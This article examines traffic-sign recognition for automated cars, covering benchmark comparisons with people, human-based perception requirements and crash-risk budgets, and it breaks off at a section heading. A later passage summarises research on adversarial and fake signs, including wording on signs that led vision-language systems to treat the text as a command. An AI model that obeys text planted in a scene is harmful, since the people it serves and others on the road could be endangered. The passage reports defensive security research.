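The human subjects saw each test image in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, then clicked one of 43 buttons to classify it. In the first experiment, 32 people classified about 400 images each, so every image had one human answer. Together they got 98.84% right.

Some participants in the first experiment may have been given harder images than others. For the second experiment, the researchers gave eight people the same 500 images. The person who did best then classified the whole test set over several sessions and got 99.22% right.

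The winning entry, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, was a committee of convolutional neural networks, which learn small visual patterns and detect them anywhere in an image. The team scaled each sign to 48 by 48 pixels and trained networks on the original images and on four versions with adjusted contrast. During training, the software randomly shifted, rotated and resized the images, so the networks never trained on exactly the same picture twice. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

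| Entry | Correct | Errors in 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 147 |
| Second-best machine, also a convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Third-best machine, a random forest | 96.14% | 488 |

Only the committee beat the average person. The result was closer in an earlier online round, which used a different test set and 36 human subjects. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) that the best machine in that round scored 98.98%. Their table lists the human score as 99.81% but ranks it below a machine's 98.97%, so 99.81% is probably a misprint for 98.81%.

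### People misread tiny digits, networks misread easy signs

The most accurate person made more than 70% of their errors on speed-limit signs, mainly in images too small to show the digits clearly. Most of their other errors were on danger signs, which are red triangles with a symbol inside. In a blurred image, an exclamation mark looks like a traffic light, and a winding road looks like a leaping deer.

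The best person made none of these errors on images larger than 45 pixels, and the 32 people in the first experiment made none above 75 pixels. With the camera in the country-road example, a sign reaches 45 pixels at a distance of about 27 metres.

The committee misread some signs that people find easy. It did worst on a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which was so overexposed in some images that its yellow centre had almost vanished. The committee misread half of the images of that sign, and those errors made up more than 15% of its total. It also misread signs with reflections or graffiti on them, and two images where careless annotation had left the sign off-centre.

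The scores by group show where the committee gained its lead:

| Group of signs | Committee | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 97.63% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.93% |
| End of a restriction | 99.72% | 98.89% | 98.89% |
| Mandatory (blue, round) | 99.89% | 100% | 99.72% |
| Danger | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.67% |
| Unique designs, such as right of way | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |

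About a third of the test images show speed limits. Going by the percentages, the committee made roughly 22 errors on those images and the best person made roughly 70. On the other images, the committee made about 46 errors and the person about 29. The committee won because it was better at reading speed limits, mostly in small images.

Identifying a sign from one small image is a useful skill, but a driver doesn't have to do it, because they can look again when the sign is closer.

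### A lead of thirty images

The committee made about 30 fewer errors than the best person. To check whether this could be luck, Stallkamp and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. The p-value was 0.014, meaning two equally good readers would differ by this much about 1.4% of the time. Working back from the p-value suggests that only about ten images were misread by both the committee and the person.

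McNemar's test assumes that every image is an independent trial, but the test set contains 30 images of each sign, so its 12,630 images show only about 421 different signs. The committee's lead is about 30 images, as many as the set contains of a single sign. Two more signs like the overexposed diamond, with 15 misread images each, would have erased the lead.

The paper does not correct for this, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Let ρ be the correlation, between images of the same sign, in the difference between the committee's result and the person's. It is 0 if the images are independent and 1 if the difference is always the same for images of the same sign. With m images per sign, the variance of the total difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the images were independent. A p-value of 0.014 corresponds to a lead of 2.47 standard errors, so with 30 images per sign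 the corrected lead is 2.47 / √(1 + 29ρ) standard errors.

The lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires ρ to be no more than about 0.02. If ρ were 0.1, the p-value would rise to about 0.21. The true value of ρ can't be calculated from the published totals, but half the images of one sign were misread, which suggests that ρ is well above zero. The committee and the best person may therefore have been equally good.

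The committee made about 79 fewer errors than the average person. This lead is more secure, and by the same calculation it would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.2.

By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 421 signs would show only that a component misreads fewer than about one sign in 140.

The test set also can't provide a per-approach error rate, because the shuffling hides which images belong together. For this reason, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), a study of how confident a sign reader should be after several images, used the 1,307 image series in the training set instead. GTSRB doesn't record the weather or the state of the camera either, so the researchers added simulated rain, darkness, haze, dirt and a steamed-up lens to the images.

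### Why beating people here does not make a car safe

The people in the experiments saw only a cropped image of each sign, with no road around it, whereas a driver can watch a sign for several seconds while approaching it and knows that a limit of 80 is unlikely in the middle of a village. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the task was unfamiliar to their subjects and did not reflect real traffic.

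The researchers set the correct answers by labelling the signs in the original camera images, where they could see the whole scene. If the committee disagreed with a label, that counted as an error. The committee outscored people who saw only the cropped images, but because of this scoring, the test could not show that it would outperform people who saw the whole scene.

Human scores on other benchmarks have been just as sensitive to the set-up. In 2015, researchers announced that their software had surpassed human performance on *ImageNet*, a large collection of photographs. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, the human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Leaving out the breeds of dog cut the best human labeller's error rate to less than 1.3%. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman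 Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found similar problems in tests of language understanding. It adds that a flawed comparison doesn't show that people are better, either. That also applies to the comparison on German traffic signs.

Because the images are cropped, the software doesn't have to find the sign. It also never has to classify an image as "none of these", as it should for an advertisement or one of the 27 sign types that the researchers discarded.

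The organisers gave every error the same weight because they considered every sign equally important, however rare. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) instead grades every possible confusion between the 43 sign types as 0, 1 or 2. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 30 gets a 1, and reading it as 50 gets a 2.

Such weights might well increase the committee's lead. The best person mostly misread speed limits, which can make a car go too fast, while a car that misses a right-of-way sign may just give way unnecessarily. But a regulator would still need to know how often the dangerous confusions happen on the road, and 421 signs are too few to estimate this.

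Even if all these objections had an answer and the committee did classify single images better than people, it would still misclassify one image in 185. Whether that is safe depends on how the rest of the car responds to an error, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

### The scores since 2011

The competition's website stayed open to new entries. GTSRB's *Results* ranks a convolutional network from a team in Seville first, with 99.71% accuracy, or about 37 errors. The gap between this network and the 2011 committee is again about 30 images.

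Small gains like this are hard to interpret, because entrants can submit repeatedly and see which images they got wrong. In the 2011 online round, some teams submitted many slightly different versions of the same method. The organisers had to limit the number of entries, since tuning software to a test set makes the software look better than it is. The GTSRB contest is now mainly of historical interest, and newer datasets cover some of what it left out.

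### Other countries and rarer signs

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined public collections from around the world into more than a million cropped images of 454 types of sign and trained 19 models on them. To test how well the models handled signs from unfamiliar countries, they also trained versions without German images and tested those on GTSRB, the German benchmark.

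| Test | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| All 454 types | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Types with fewer than 40 test images | 92.9% | 80.9% |
| German signs, after training without German images | 95.0% | 90.1% |

The best model in the last row made about nine times as many errors as the 2011 committee. Part of the difference may come from the longer list of labels, since signs are easier to confuse when there are 454 types instead of 43. But a carmaker that sells the same car in many countries needs the longer list.

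The figures in the first three rows could be too high. Zhao and colleagues kept altered copies of the same image together when they divided the data, but they don't describe doing this for different images of the same physical sign. If images of one sign were in both the training and test sets, the models could have scored higher than they would on signs that weren't in the training set.

### Night

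For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) collected about 10,000 night-time images in six Indian districts, using phones and a cheap action camera. They included labels for damaged signs, advertisements and signs that nobody could identify.

Three models trained on daytime images of eight types of sign correctly labelled between 72% and 84% of cropped signs in night-time images. Adding an equal number of night-time images to the training data raised their accuracy to between 89% and 94%.

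Finding the signs was much harder. Researchers usually score detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a detector misses signs or reports false ones. The two detectors trained only on daytime images scored between 5% and 6% at night, and above 90% once their training included night-time images. The drop, which good daytime results would not have predicted, may have causes besides darkness, such as a change of camera.

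Signs are not always harder to detect at night, though. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, tested a system at Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar. It missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. The reflective coating on signs shows up strongly in headlights and lidar, and Lazar and colleagues think slower driving at night also gives the system more frames of each sign. They warn that the night figure may be too low, because the people checking the results can also overlook distant signs in the dark.

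### Finding signs in a full scene

The Qualcomm test covered more than 2,500 hours of driving, in a dataset from over 60 countries. The system missed 0.49% of signs overall and 1.16% on highways, where it did worst. On a smaller set of recordings chosen to be difficult, with heavy traffic and frequent obstructions, it missed 26% of signs, and 29% of the signs it reported were false positives. A supplier could truthfully quote either miss rate, so a requirement has to specify the scenes as well as the miss rate.

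Location also affected the detector's score. A version trained on European data scored 0.55 on European roads by a strict form of average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide data, although the sensors were the same. Training on the worldwide data raised the score to 0.65.

The system also tries to work out which signs apply to the car, using their distance from the lanes. It recognised 89% of the relevant signs, but more than a third of the signs it marked as relevant did not apply to the car.

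Smaller detectors, of the kind that might run on a cheap computer in a car, do less well. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (Maruf, Sadaf and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 84.0% on a German collection of full road scenes, 79.4% on a Chinese one and 74.7% on a Bangladeshi one. The German figure was the best of the five detectors compared. It isn't directly comparable with 99.46% on cropped signs, because mAP also penalises false alarms and poorly placed boxes. But the labelling task was easier, because the detector only had to sort the German signs into four broad groups and did not have to tell a 60 from an 80.

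### Models that have read the rulebook

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, might recognise a sign without special training because the text they learned from described it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, three older models of this kind got fewer than 18% of signs right without training on the dataset. After training, one of them reached 97.0%, the best result in the study, using written descriptions of each sign's meaning.

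In *SignRAG*, Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of GPT-5, on 303 official sign designs from Ohio. Both scored below 10%. These scores may be a poor measure of how well the models see signs, because the study identifies signs by official codes such as R2-1, and a model could understand a sign without knowing its code.

Splitting up the task worked much better. One model describes the sign in words, a database finds the five official designs with the most similar descriptions, and a second model chooses among them. This method got 95.6% of the clean designs right, but only 82.5% of signs filmed on Ohio roads. It took four seconds on average, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres. The descriptions deliberately leave out the number on a speed-limit sign so that one database entry can cover every limit, which means the method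 can correctly identify such a sign without saying what the limit is.

Some traffic signs carry too much information for a single label. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) tested models on large panels that combine arrows, text and several symbols. General-purpose models miscounted the arrows or assigned a ban on U-turns to the wrong lane. Training models to break each panel into parts, such as a lane, a direction or a warning, improved the results with only 726 examples. None of GTSRB's 43 labels describes such a panel, and a model that reads two of three lanes correctly is hard to score as either correct or incorrect.

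## Requiring the machine to see whatever a person can see

On the German benchmark, the winning networks misread some overexposed signs that people found easy. A developer could write a requirement that rules out such errors. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. Hu, Salay and colleagues offered this rule as part of a specification for perception, and did not expect anyone to write a full one.

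### Invisible noise and a false traffic light

In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues demonstrate the idea on one street photograph from a public driving dataset. They ran YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on the photograph, then added Gaussian noise, which shifts the value of each pixel by a small random amount, and ran the detector again. The second time, it labelled a sign near the traffic lights as another traffic light and found a car it had missed before.

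Finding the car was an improvement, but it still broke the rule, because noise should not change any output. Other changes to the image should alter the output in a predictable way. If an engineer shifts the whole image to the left, the box around the sign should move left by the same amount and the label should stay the same.

Hu and colleagues used a formula called the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) to predict whether a person would notice the noise. The formula draws on research into human eyesight, but nobody asked people whether they could see the noise, and a rule based on what people can see needs that evidence. For this photograph, the formula gave a variance of 0.067 as the limit of invisible noise. That seems much too high, because if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise at the limit would typically shift a pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which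 anyone would notice. The noise that misled the detector had a variance of only 0.001, a typical shift of about 3%, so the example still holds even if the limit was wrong.

### Which changes to test, and how to measure them

The group collected that evidence for its next study, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022). They first chose which changes to test, taking candidates from a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision.

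Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues had built the checklist in *CV-HAZOP* using hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which safety engineers go through a system part by part and use a fixed set of prompts, called guide words, to imagine failures. They divided the route from a light source to the vision software into seven locations, such as the air, the objects in view and the camera's optics. They described these locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with each of 17 guide words. For example, "no" applied to a surface suggests one that reflects no light, and "part of" suggests an object partly hidden by another. Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 entries, since some suggested several hazards and others none.

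Hu and colleagues counted 1,470 entries in the hazard list, probably in a later version, and kept the 954 that they could represent by changing a single image. Two software libraries offered 50 ways of altering images. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those 45 could also vary smoothly from slight to severe. Many of the 31 represented the same hazard, so the group chose one for each hazard, leaving eight. The eight include frost on the lens but not an object half hidden by another.

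They also needed a common scale. A software setting such as "brightness +30%" will not do, because it makes a dark photograph clearer and a bright one harder to see. Their visual-change score, written Δv, instead uses a formula called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information that people could see in the original survives in the altered image:

- Δv = 0 if VSNR predicts that people cannot see the change, or if VIF is above 1, which means the change made the image clearer.
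- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

A score of 0 means no visible damage, and 1 means nothing recognisable is left. In the study's examples, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a heavily blurred one scores 0.985.

### The two preservation requirements

The human-tolerated range is the range of scores within which people's recognition does not measurably worsen. Hu and colleagues set two requirements for a perception component within this range.

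Correctness-preservation means that accuracy must not fall. Let A₀ be the component's accuracy on the original images, and A(t) its accuracy on altered images with a score of at most t. If people's accuracy holds up to a score of t_c, the requirement is

A(t_c) ≥ A₀.

Prediction-preservation means that labels must not change. Let S(t) be the share of altered images, with a score of at most t, that get the same label as their originals. If people's answers stay consistent up to a score of t_p, the requirement is

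S(t_p) ≥ S₀.

S₀ is the share of labels that stay the same under the smallest changes. Comparing the originals with themselves would set the target at 100%, which may be unattainable.

The study illustrates both requirements with ResNet50, a standard network, and three photographs, each brightened slightly and then strongly. The network correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions, so its accuracy is 33% before and after, and it meets the first requirement. It keeps its original label on all three slightly brightened images but on only five of the six brightened images overall, which is 83% against a target of 100%, so it fails the second.

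A practical advantage of prediction-preservation is that it can be tested without correct labels. A developer could take a million unlabelled images from a fleet's cameras, add frost to them and count how often the output changes.

### Two hundred milliseconds to spot a car

To find t_c and t_p, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals.

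The researchers sorted the images into bands by visual-change score, smoothed the results, and looked for the first band in which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They did the same for consistency, and repeated the experiment with four of the changes on *CIFAR-10*, a collection of very low-resolution pictures. These are the thresholds they found:

| Change | ImageNet photographs: t_c | t_p | CIFAR-10 pictures: t_c | t_p |
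|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(The study's running text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness in ImageNet photographs, which does not match its own table.)

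People could still tell cars from other things when blur had removed, by this measure, up to 98% of the visual information. This is partly because the task was easy. A car's outline is still visible in a picture that is too blurred for anyone to read the digits on a speed-limit sign.

### Thirteen models and no passes

The group then tested 13 networks that other researchers had trained, some specifically to withstand damaged images. To test ResNet50 on Gaussian noise, they drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within the range that people tolerate. Accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, which means the network made about twice as many errors.

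To pass, a network has to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not dropped. The test adds a margin for chance, 1.645 times the standard deviation of the estimate, and the total must be zero or less:

- Accuracy: 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, so ResNet50 fails.
- Consistency: 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085, so it fails again.

None of the other networks passed either requirement for any of the changes tested. The table gives the smallest and largest shortfalls among the networks, in percentage points, before the margin for chance is applied. A negative number means a network did better than its target.

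| Images and change | Shortfall in accuracy | Shortfall in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.84 to 8.03 | 1.94 to 10.30 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 1.79 to 3.73 | 3.87 to 6.45 |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 1.90 to 5.34 | 1.74 to 4.30 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG compression | 2.14 to 5.93 | 2.17 to 6.25 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.11 to 0.45 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| ImageNet, frost | 0.20 to 0.50 | −0.27 to 0.20 |
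| ImageNet, brightness | 0.12 to 0.39 | −0.50 to 0.63 |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 0.27 to 0.53 | −0.17 to 0.51 |

The networks for ImageNet photographs came close, and four of them beat the target for consistency on at least one kind of change. The tests exposed weaknesses that an existing benchmark of damaged images had not. One network ranked second of seven on that benchmark for accuracy on compressed images, but last in these tests for keeping its labels.

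Hu and colleagues were not surprised that every network failed, since none had trained on images covering the whole range of damage that humans tolerate. But the test is stricter than the requirement. If a network's accuracy stayed the same, the estimated drop would be about zero, and adding the margin would make the total positive, which is a fail, about 95% of the time. In practice, a network passes only if it does measurably better on damaged images than on clean ones. ResNet50 had almost no room to do better. Even if it had labelled every noisy image correctly, it would still have failed, with a result of −0.0047 + 0.0100 = 0.0053, assuming the same standard deviation.

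By contrast, the researchers counted a drop in human accuracy only if it was statistically significant. If 250 answers fell into one band and people were right 95% of the time on the originals, the test would detect only a drop of more than two points, whereas ResNet50 failed over a drop of less than half a point. The standard remedy in drug trials is to agree in advance on a drop too small to matter and test whether the real one is smaller. With a permitted drop of two points, ResNet50 would have passed the noise check comfortably. But someone would have to justify the two points, which for a car means knowing what the extra errors would do on the road.

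### Altered signs that fool cars but not drivers

Frost and noise are accidental, but someone can also deliberately alter a sign so that software misreads it while people still read it correctly. Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers at four American universities had used stickers to make a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first altered signs to mislead a commercial car's sign reader. *Invisible Reflections* used infrared light, which some cameras record but drivers cannot see.

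Most such experiments used research software, so it was unclear how far their results applied to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested three published types of alteration on four recent models from best-selling brands. The study covered 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, one model failed to detect a stop sign in all three runs. Overall, the alterations succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

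This is fairly reassuring, but three runs are not many. An alteration that worked half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The cars were also moving at 5 mph in bright sunshine, so their cameras had good light and plenty of time to read each sign.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low success rate. Three of the four models kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers removed the sign for a minute. The camera therefore has to misread an altered sign throughout the approach for the attack to work, because the car retains a single correct reading. Fake signs are more of a problem for the same reason, since the car also retains a single false reading. According to UC Irvine (2025), the study's lead author said that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected".

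Fake signs succeeded much more often in a later test on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes artificial designs that recognition software takes for traffic signs. Cars from leading brands drove past designs imitating a 5 km/h speed limit and a children-crossing sign, and displayed them as real signs in 97% of runs. When 121 people looked at pictures of such designs, only 21% thought they showed a real sign, against 90% for a genuine one. A further experiment suggests that this difference arises because people rely more on a sign's wording than detectors do. When a stop-sign design left out the word "stop", only 19% of people's answers identified it as a stop sign, while a detector still identified it as one 82% of the time.

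In both studies of commercial cars, the researchers recorded what the car displayed to its driver, not how it drove.

Some newer systems can also go wrong after reading a sign correctly. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes signs whose wording changes the decisions of AI systems that process both language and images. The systems treated the text as a command, whereas a driver would read it and carry on. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reported that this worked up to 95% of the time in simulations and with model vehicles, although the rate varied greatly between AI models. Black-and-white stripes can also make a vision system misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

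The two preservation requirements would probably not catch a network that misreads altered signs, even though a rule based on what people can see seems well suited to the problem. The visual-change score is designed for changes such as blur, noise and colour shifts, but a sticker covers only part of the sign. More importantly, the test applies changes at random and averages the results, whereas a vandal would look for a change that works. If one pattern in a million fools a network, its average accuracy will hardly change. Hu and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to other researchers, so a developer would need a separate requirement for such attacks.

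### A glance is not a drive

The experiment showed people each image for a fifth of a second, far less time than a driver has while approaching a sign. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by the same group, explains that the short display limits how much the brain can process an image repeatedly. This makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes each image only once.

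In a safety requirement, what a driver would see matters more than fairness to the network. With more time to look, people would probably recognise cars through thicker frost, which would widen the human-tolerated range and make the requirement stricter. Hu and colleagues respond to the opposite objection, that human performance may be too hard for machines to match. They kept the human standard to keep the comparison fair, and suggested that networks might reach it by training on damaged images.

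The participants were also not chosen as drivers. They had to pass a qualification test and some sanity checks, but the thresholds reflect how ordinary internet users perform when working quickly for pay. A regulator who wants an ADS to match a careful and competent driver would have reason to ask for different participants, or at least for more viewing time.

### Thresholds that do not travel

People tolerated frost up to a score of 0.84 in the ImageNet photographs but only 0.61 in the low-resolution CIFAR-10 pictures. Hu and colleagues accept that each set of thresholds applies to one task and one kind of image. To check whether the choice of ImageNet photographs mattered, they recalculated the results from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. The results barely changed, but some agreement was inevitable because the subsets shared many images and both came from the full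 set they were compared with.

A company that makes a sign reader would therefore have to run its own experiment, with signs photographed through its own camera. Hu and colleagues calculate that 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds each take 1,000 seconds of viewing for each kind of change, compared with perhaps 600,000 seconds to label a training set. The 1,000 seconds exclude the time people need to choose an answer, which is longer with 43 signs than with "car" and "not car". But even ten times the effort would be a small part of the cost of developing a car.

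The company would also have to decide which changes to include. *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. The group's poster outlines an approach that takes written descriptions of hazardous situations, extracts how each would change the scene, and matches that to an available image change. Some changes have no match. In 2020 the group listed as open questions how to handle a pedestrian who puts on different clothes and a shadow that covers part of an object. Both are common on roads, and neither closely resembles adding noise to an image.

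The 2022 experiments were also limited to classifying whole images. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detection by splitting the task into locating objects and labelling them. A detector's precision is the share of its reports that are right. It equals the share that locate an object correctly, multiplied by the share of those that also label it correctly. The paper sets a human-based requirement for each part and proves that a detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task.

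Scoring a detector separately on finding people and on labelling them shows engineers what to fix. Two person detectors had the same overall score, an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, the first scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for labelling them, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. Since missing a person is usually worse than mislabelling one, the second might be the better choice for a car.

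### Comparing people and networks at every level of damage

The 2022 requirements average a network's results over the whole range that humans tolerate, so good results in light frost can hide bad ones in thick frost. The average also depends on how much light and thick frost the testers include. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

Shen and colleagues instead plotted accuracy against the visual-change score from 0 to 1, once for people and once for each network, and compared the two curves. Their main index is

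1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve).

The index equals 1 if the network is never worse than people. Suppose people are right 90% of the time at every level of damage, while a network matches them over the first half of the scale and drops to 60% over the second. The area between their curves is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the index is 1 − 0.15 / 0.90 = 0.83. Unlike a single average, the curves also show the levels of damage at which the network does worse than people.

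This time 7,718 people sorted images into 16 categories, and the researchers compared them with 21 networks on 14 kinds of damage. No network matched human accuracy over the full range. The gap was largest for blur, which a wet windscreen can cause. Under Gaussian noise, three networks matched people for consistency, and the same three were more accurate than people once the score passed 0.85, where the noise is so heavy that people are close to guessing.

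The study also found that four kinds of random noise reduced people's accuracy in much the same way, but that some kinds reduced networks' accuracy more than others did. Engineers can therefore measure people on one kind of noise and reuse the result for the other three, but they have to test the network on all four.

Shen and colleagues also tried the remedy that the 2022 study had suggested. They trained a standard ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 images. Its accuracy index rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost, from 0.57 to 0.77 for the blur that rough glass produces, and from 0.64 to 0.83 for another kind of blur. These are large gains for little effort, but the network still performed well below people. The gains are also weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of damage, because it was trained on the same kinds that the test used.

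### Steady, wrong and no better than a person

A sign reader that labels every 60 sign as 80, in both clear and frosty images, would satisfy both preservation requirements, because its accuracy on those signs stays at zero and its labels never change. Under the correctness requirement, the worse of two components can also pass while the better one fails. A component that reads 90% of signs correctly with or without frost passes, while one that reads 99% of clear signs and 98% of frosty signs fails, even though it is more accurate in both conditions. Developers therefore have to combine these requirements with a minimum accuracy on undamaged images.

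The rule requires nothing of the machine when people can't see something themselves. If they can't make out a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, the image lies outside the human-tolerated range, even though a lidar might detect that pedestrian easily. The group has always presented human performance as a minimum. In 2020 it wrote of "minimal" expected behaviour, and the 2023 presentation of DecompoVision quotes the view that a trustworthy model should "at least reach human performance". A manufacturer that treated this minimum as the whole requirement could excuse failures that automated vehicles might prevent.

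The rule is most useful for conditions that a maker might otherwise leave out of its tests. It gives an engineer an evidence-based reason to insist that a sign reader work in a particular thickness of frost. It doesn't determine how many signs the reader may misread in that frost, or on a clear day, because that limit depends on how often a misread sign leads to a crash.

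## Working back from a crash target to a permitted error rate

Engineers in aviation and similar industries usually set permitted error rates from the top down. They decide how often the whole system may fail dangerously, then divide that figure among the hazards and components that could cause such a failure. For a car, the figure is a permitted crash probability, called a risk budget. The division is simple until it reaches perception, where engineers have to work out how many frames the system must get wrong to cause a crash.

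### One error in tens of millions of decisions

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, skips that step. In the example, a car must decide whether the object ahead is a person or a plastic bag it can drive through. A false positive makes the car brake for a bag, while a false negative may kill someone. Lala uses a single division to calculate how rare false negatives must be for the car to match human drivers.

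Human driving in the United States causes about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in 1.8 million hours. Lala assumes that a car makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour on a highway in daylight, and 100 in city traffic, at night or in bad weather. Dividing the death rate by these numbers gives a limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ false negatives per decision in easy conditions (one in 18 million) and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in hard ones (one in 180 million). According to Lala, a false-negative rate of 0.01% to 0.1% is considered excellent for most machine-learning software, but even 0.01% is about 1,800 times the limit for easy conditions.

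The calculation assumes that every road death results from a failure of human perception. Lala points out that if only some do, the limit for the machine becomes stricter. The calculation also assumes that every false negative kills someone, which makes the limit stricter than it needs to be. If only one miss in a thousand were fatal, because the car usually detected the person a moment later, the limit could be a thousand times looser. The number of decisions is also a guess. Lala thinks drivers in difficult conditions probably make a critical decision every few seconds, and at one every three seconds the limit would fall to about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate usefully shows that ordinary accuracy figures are far too low if every error is deadly, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

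### From a crash to a pattern of errors

A perception component processes tens of thousands of frames an hour, and most of its errors do no harm. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) offer a template for the part of a safety case that connects crashes to errors in individual frames. They found that earlier safety cases left this part out. One set a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for a vehicle whose detector was expected to identify traffic lights correctly in 87% of images, but it did not show how the detector's accuracy affected the number of crashes.

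The method's basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern. It consists of a driving situation in which some action by the car would cause a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would lead the car to take that action. For example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the perception component misses an approaching car for long enough, or misjudges its speed, the waiting car will pull out in front of it.

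Each pattern gets a share of the risk budget. If two patterns can occur in the same drive, engineers treat the overlap as a separate pattern so that no crash counts twice. Part of the budget has to cover crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this remainder on NHTSA's list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. That assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers, but they may well crash in new ways too.

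The crash probability for each pattern is the product of three numbers:

- exposure, which is how often the driving situation occurs
- the misperception rate, which is how often the component makes a dangerous sequence of errors in that situation
- the crash rate, which is how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

Of the three, normally only the misperception rate depends on the perception component, so developers who retrain that component do not have to redo the rest of the argument. They can also measure the rate separately in conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or low sun, and weight each result by how common the condition is.

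The hard part is finding the dangerous sequences of errors. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues, explains why engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia doubted they could simply divide a safety requirement among components. The planning software adapts to what it receives, every component is somewhat inaccurate, and whether an error in one matters can depend on the others. The paper proposes running a driving scenario in a simulator many times, adding a different sequence of errors to the car's picture of its surroundings each time, and recording which sequences the car survives.

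The number of possible error sequences is enormous, since each object's position, speed and type could be wrong at every time step. Singh and colleagues suggest testing only errors about objects that the car might hit, and leaving out the simulated camera images so that a ten-second scenario runs in milliseconds. The method can show which errors the car tolerates in a given scenario, but not how often the perception component will make errors that the car doesn't tolerate.

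### Fourteen missed frames

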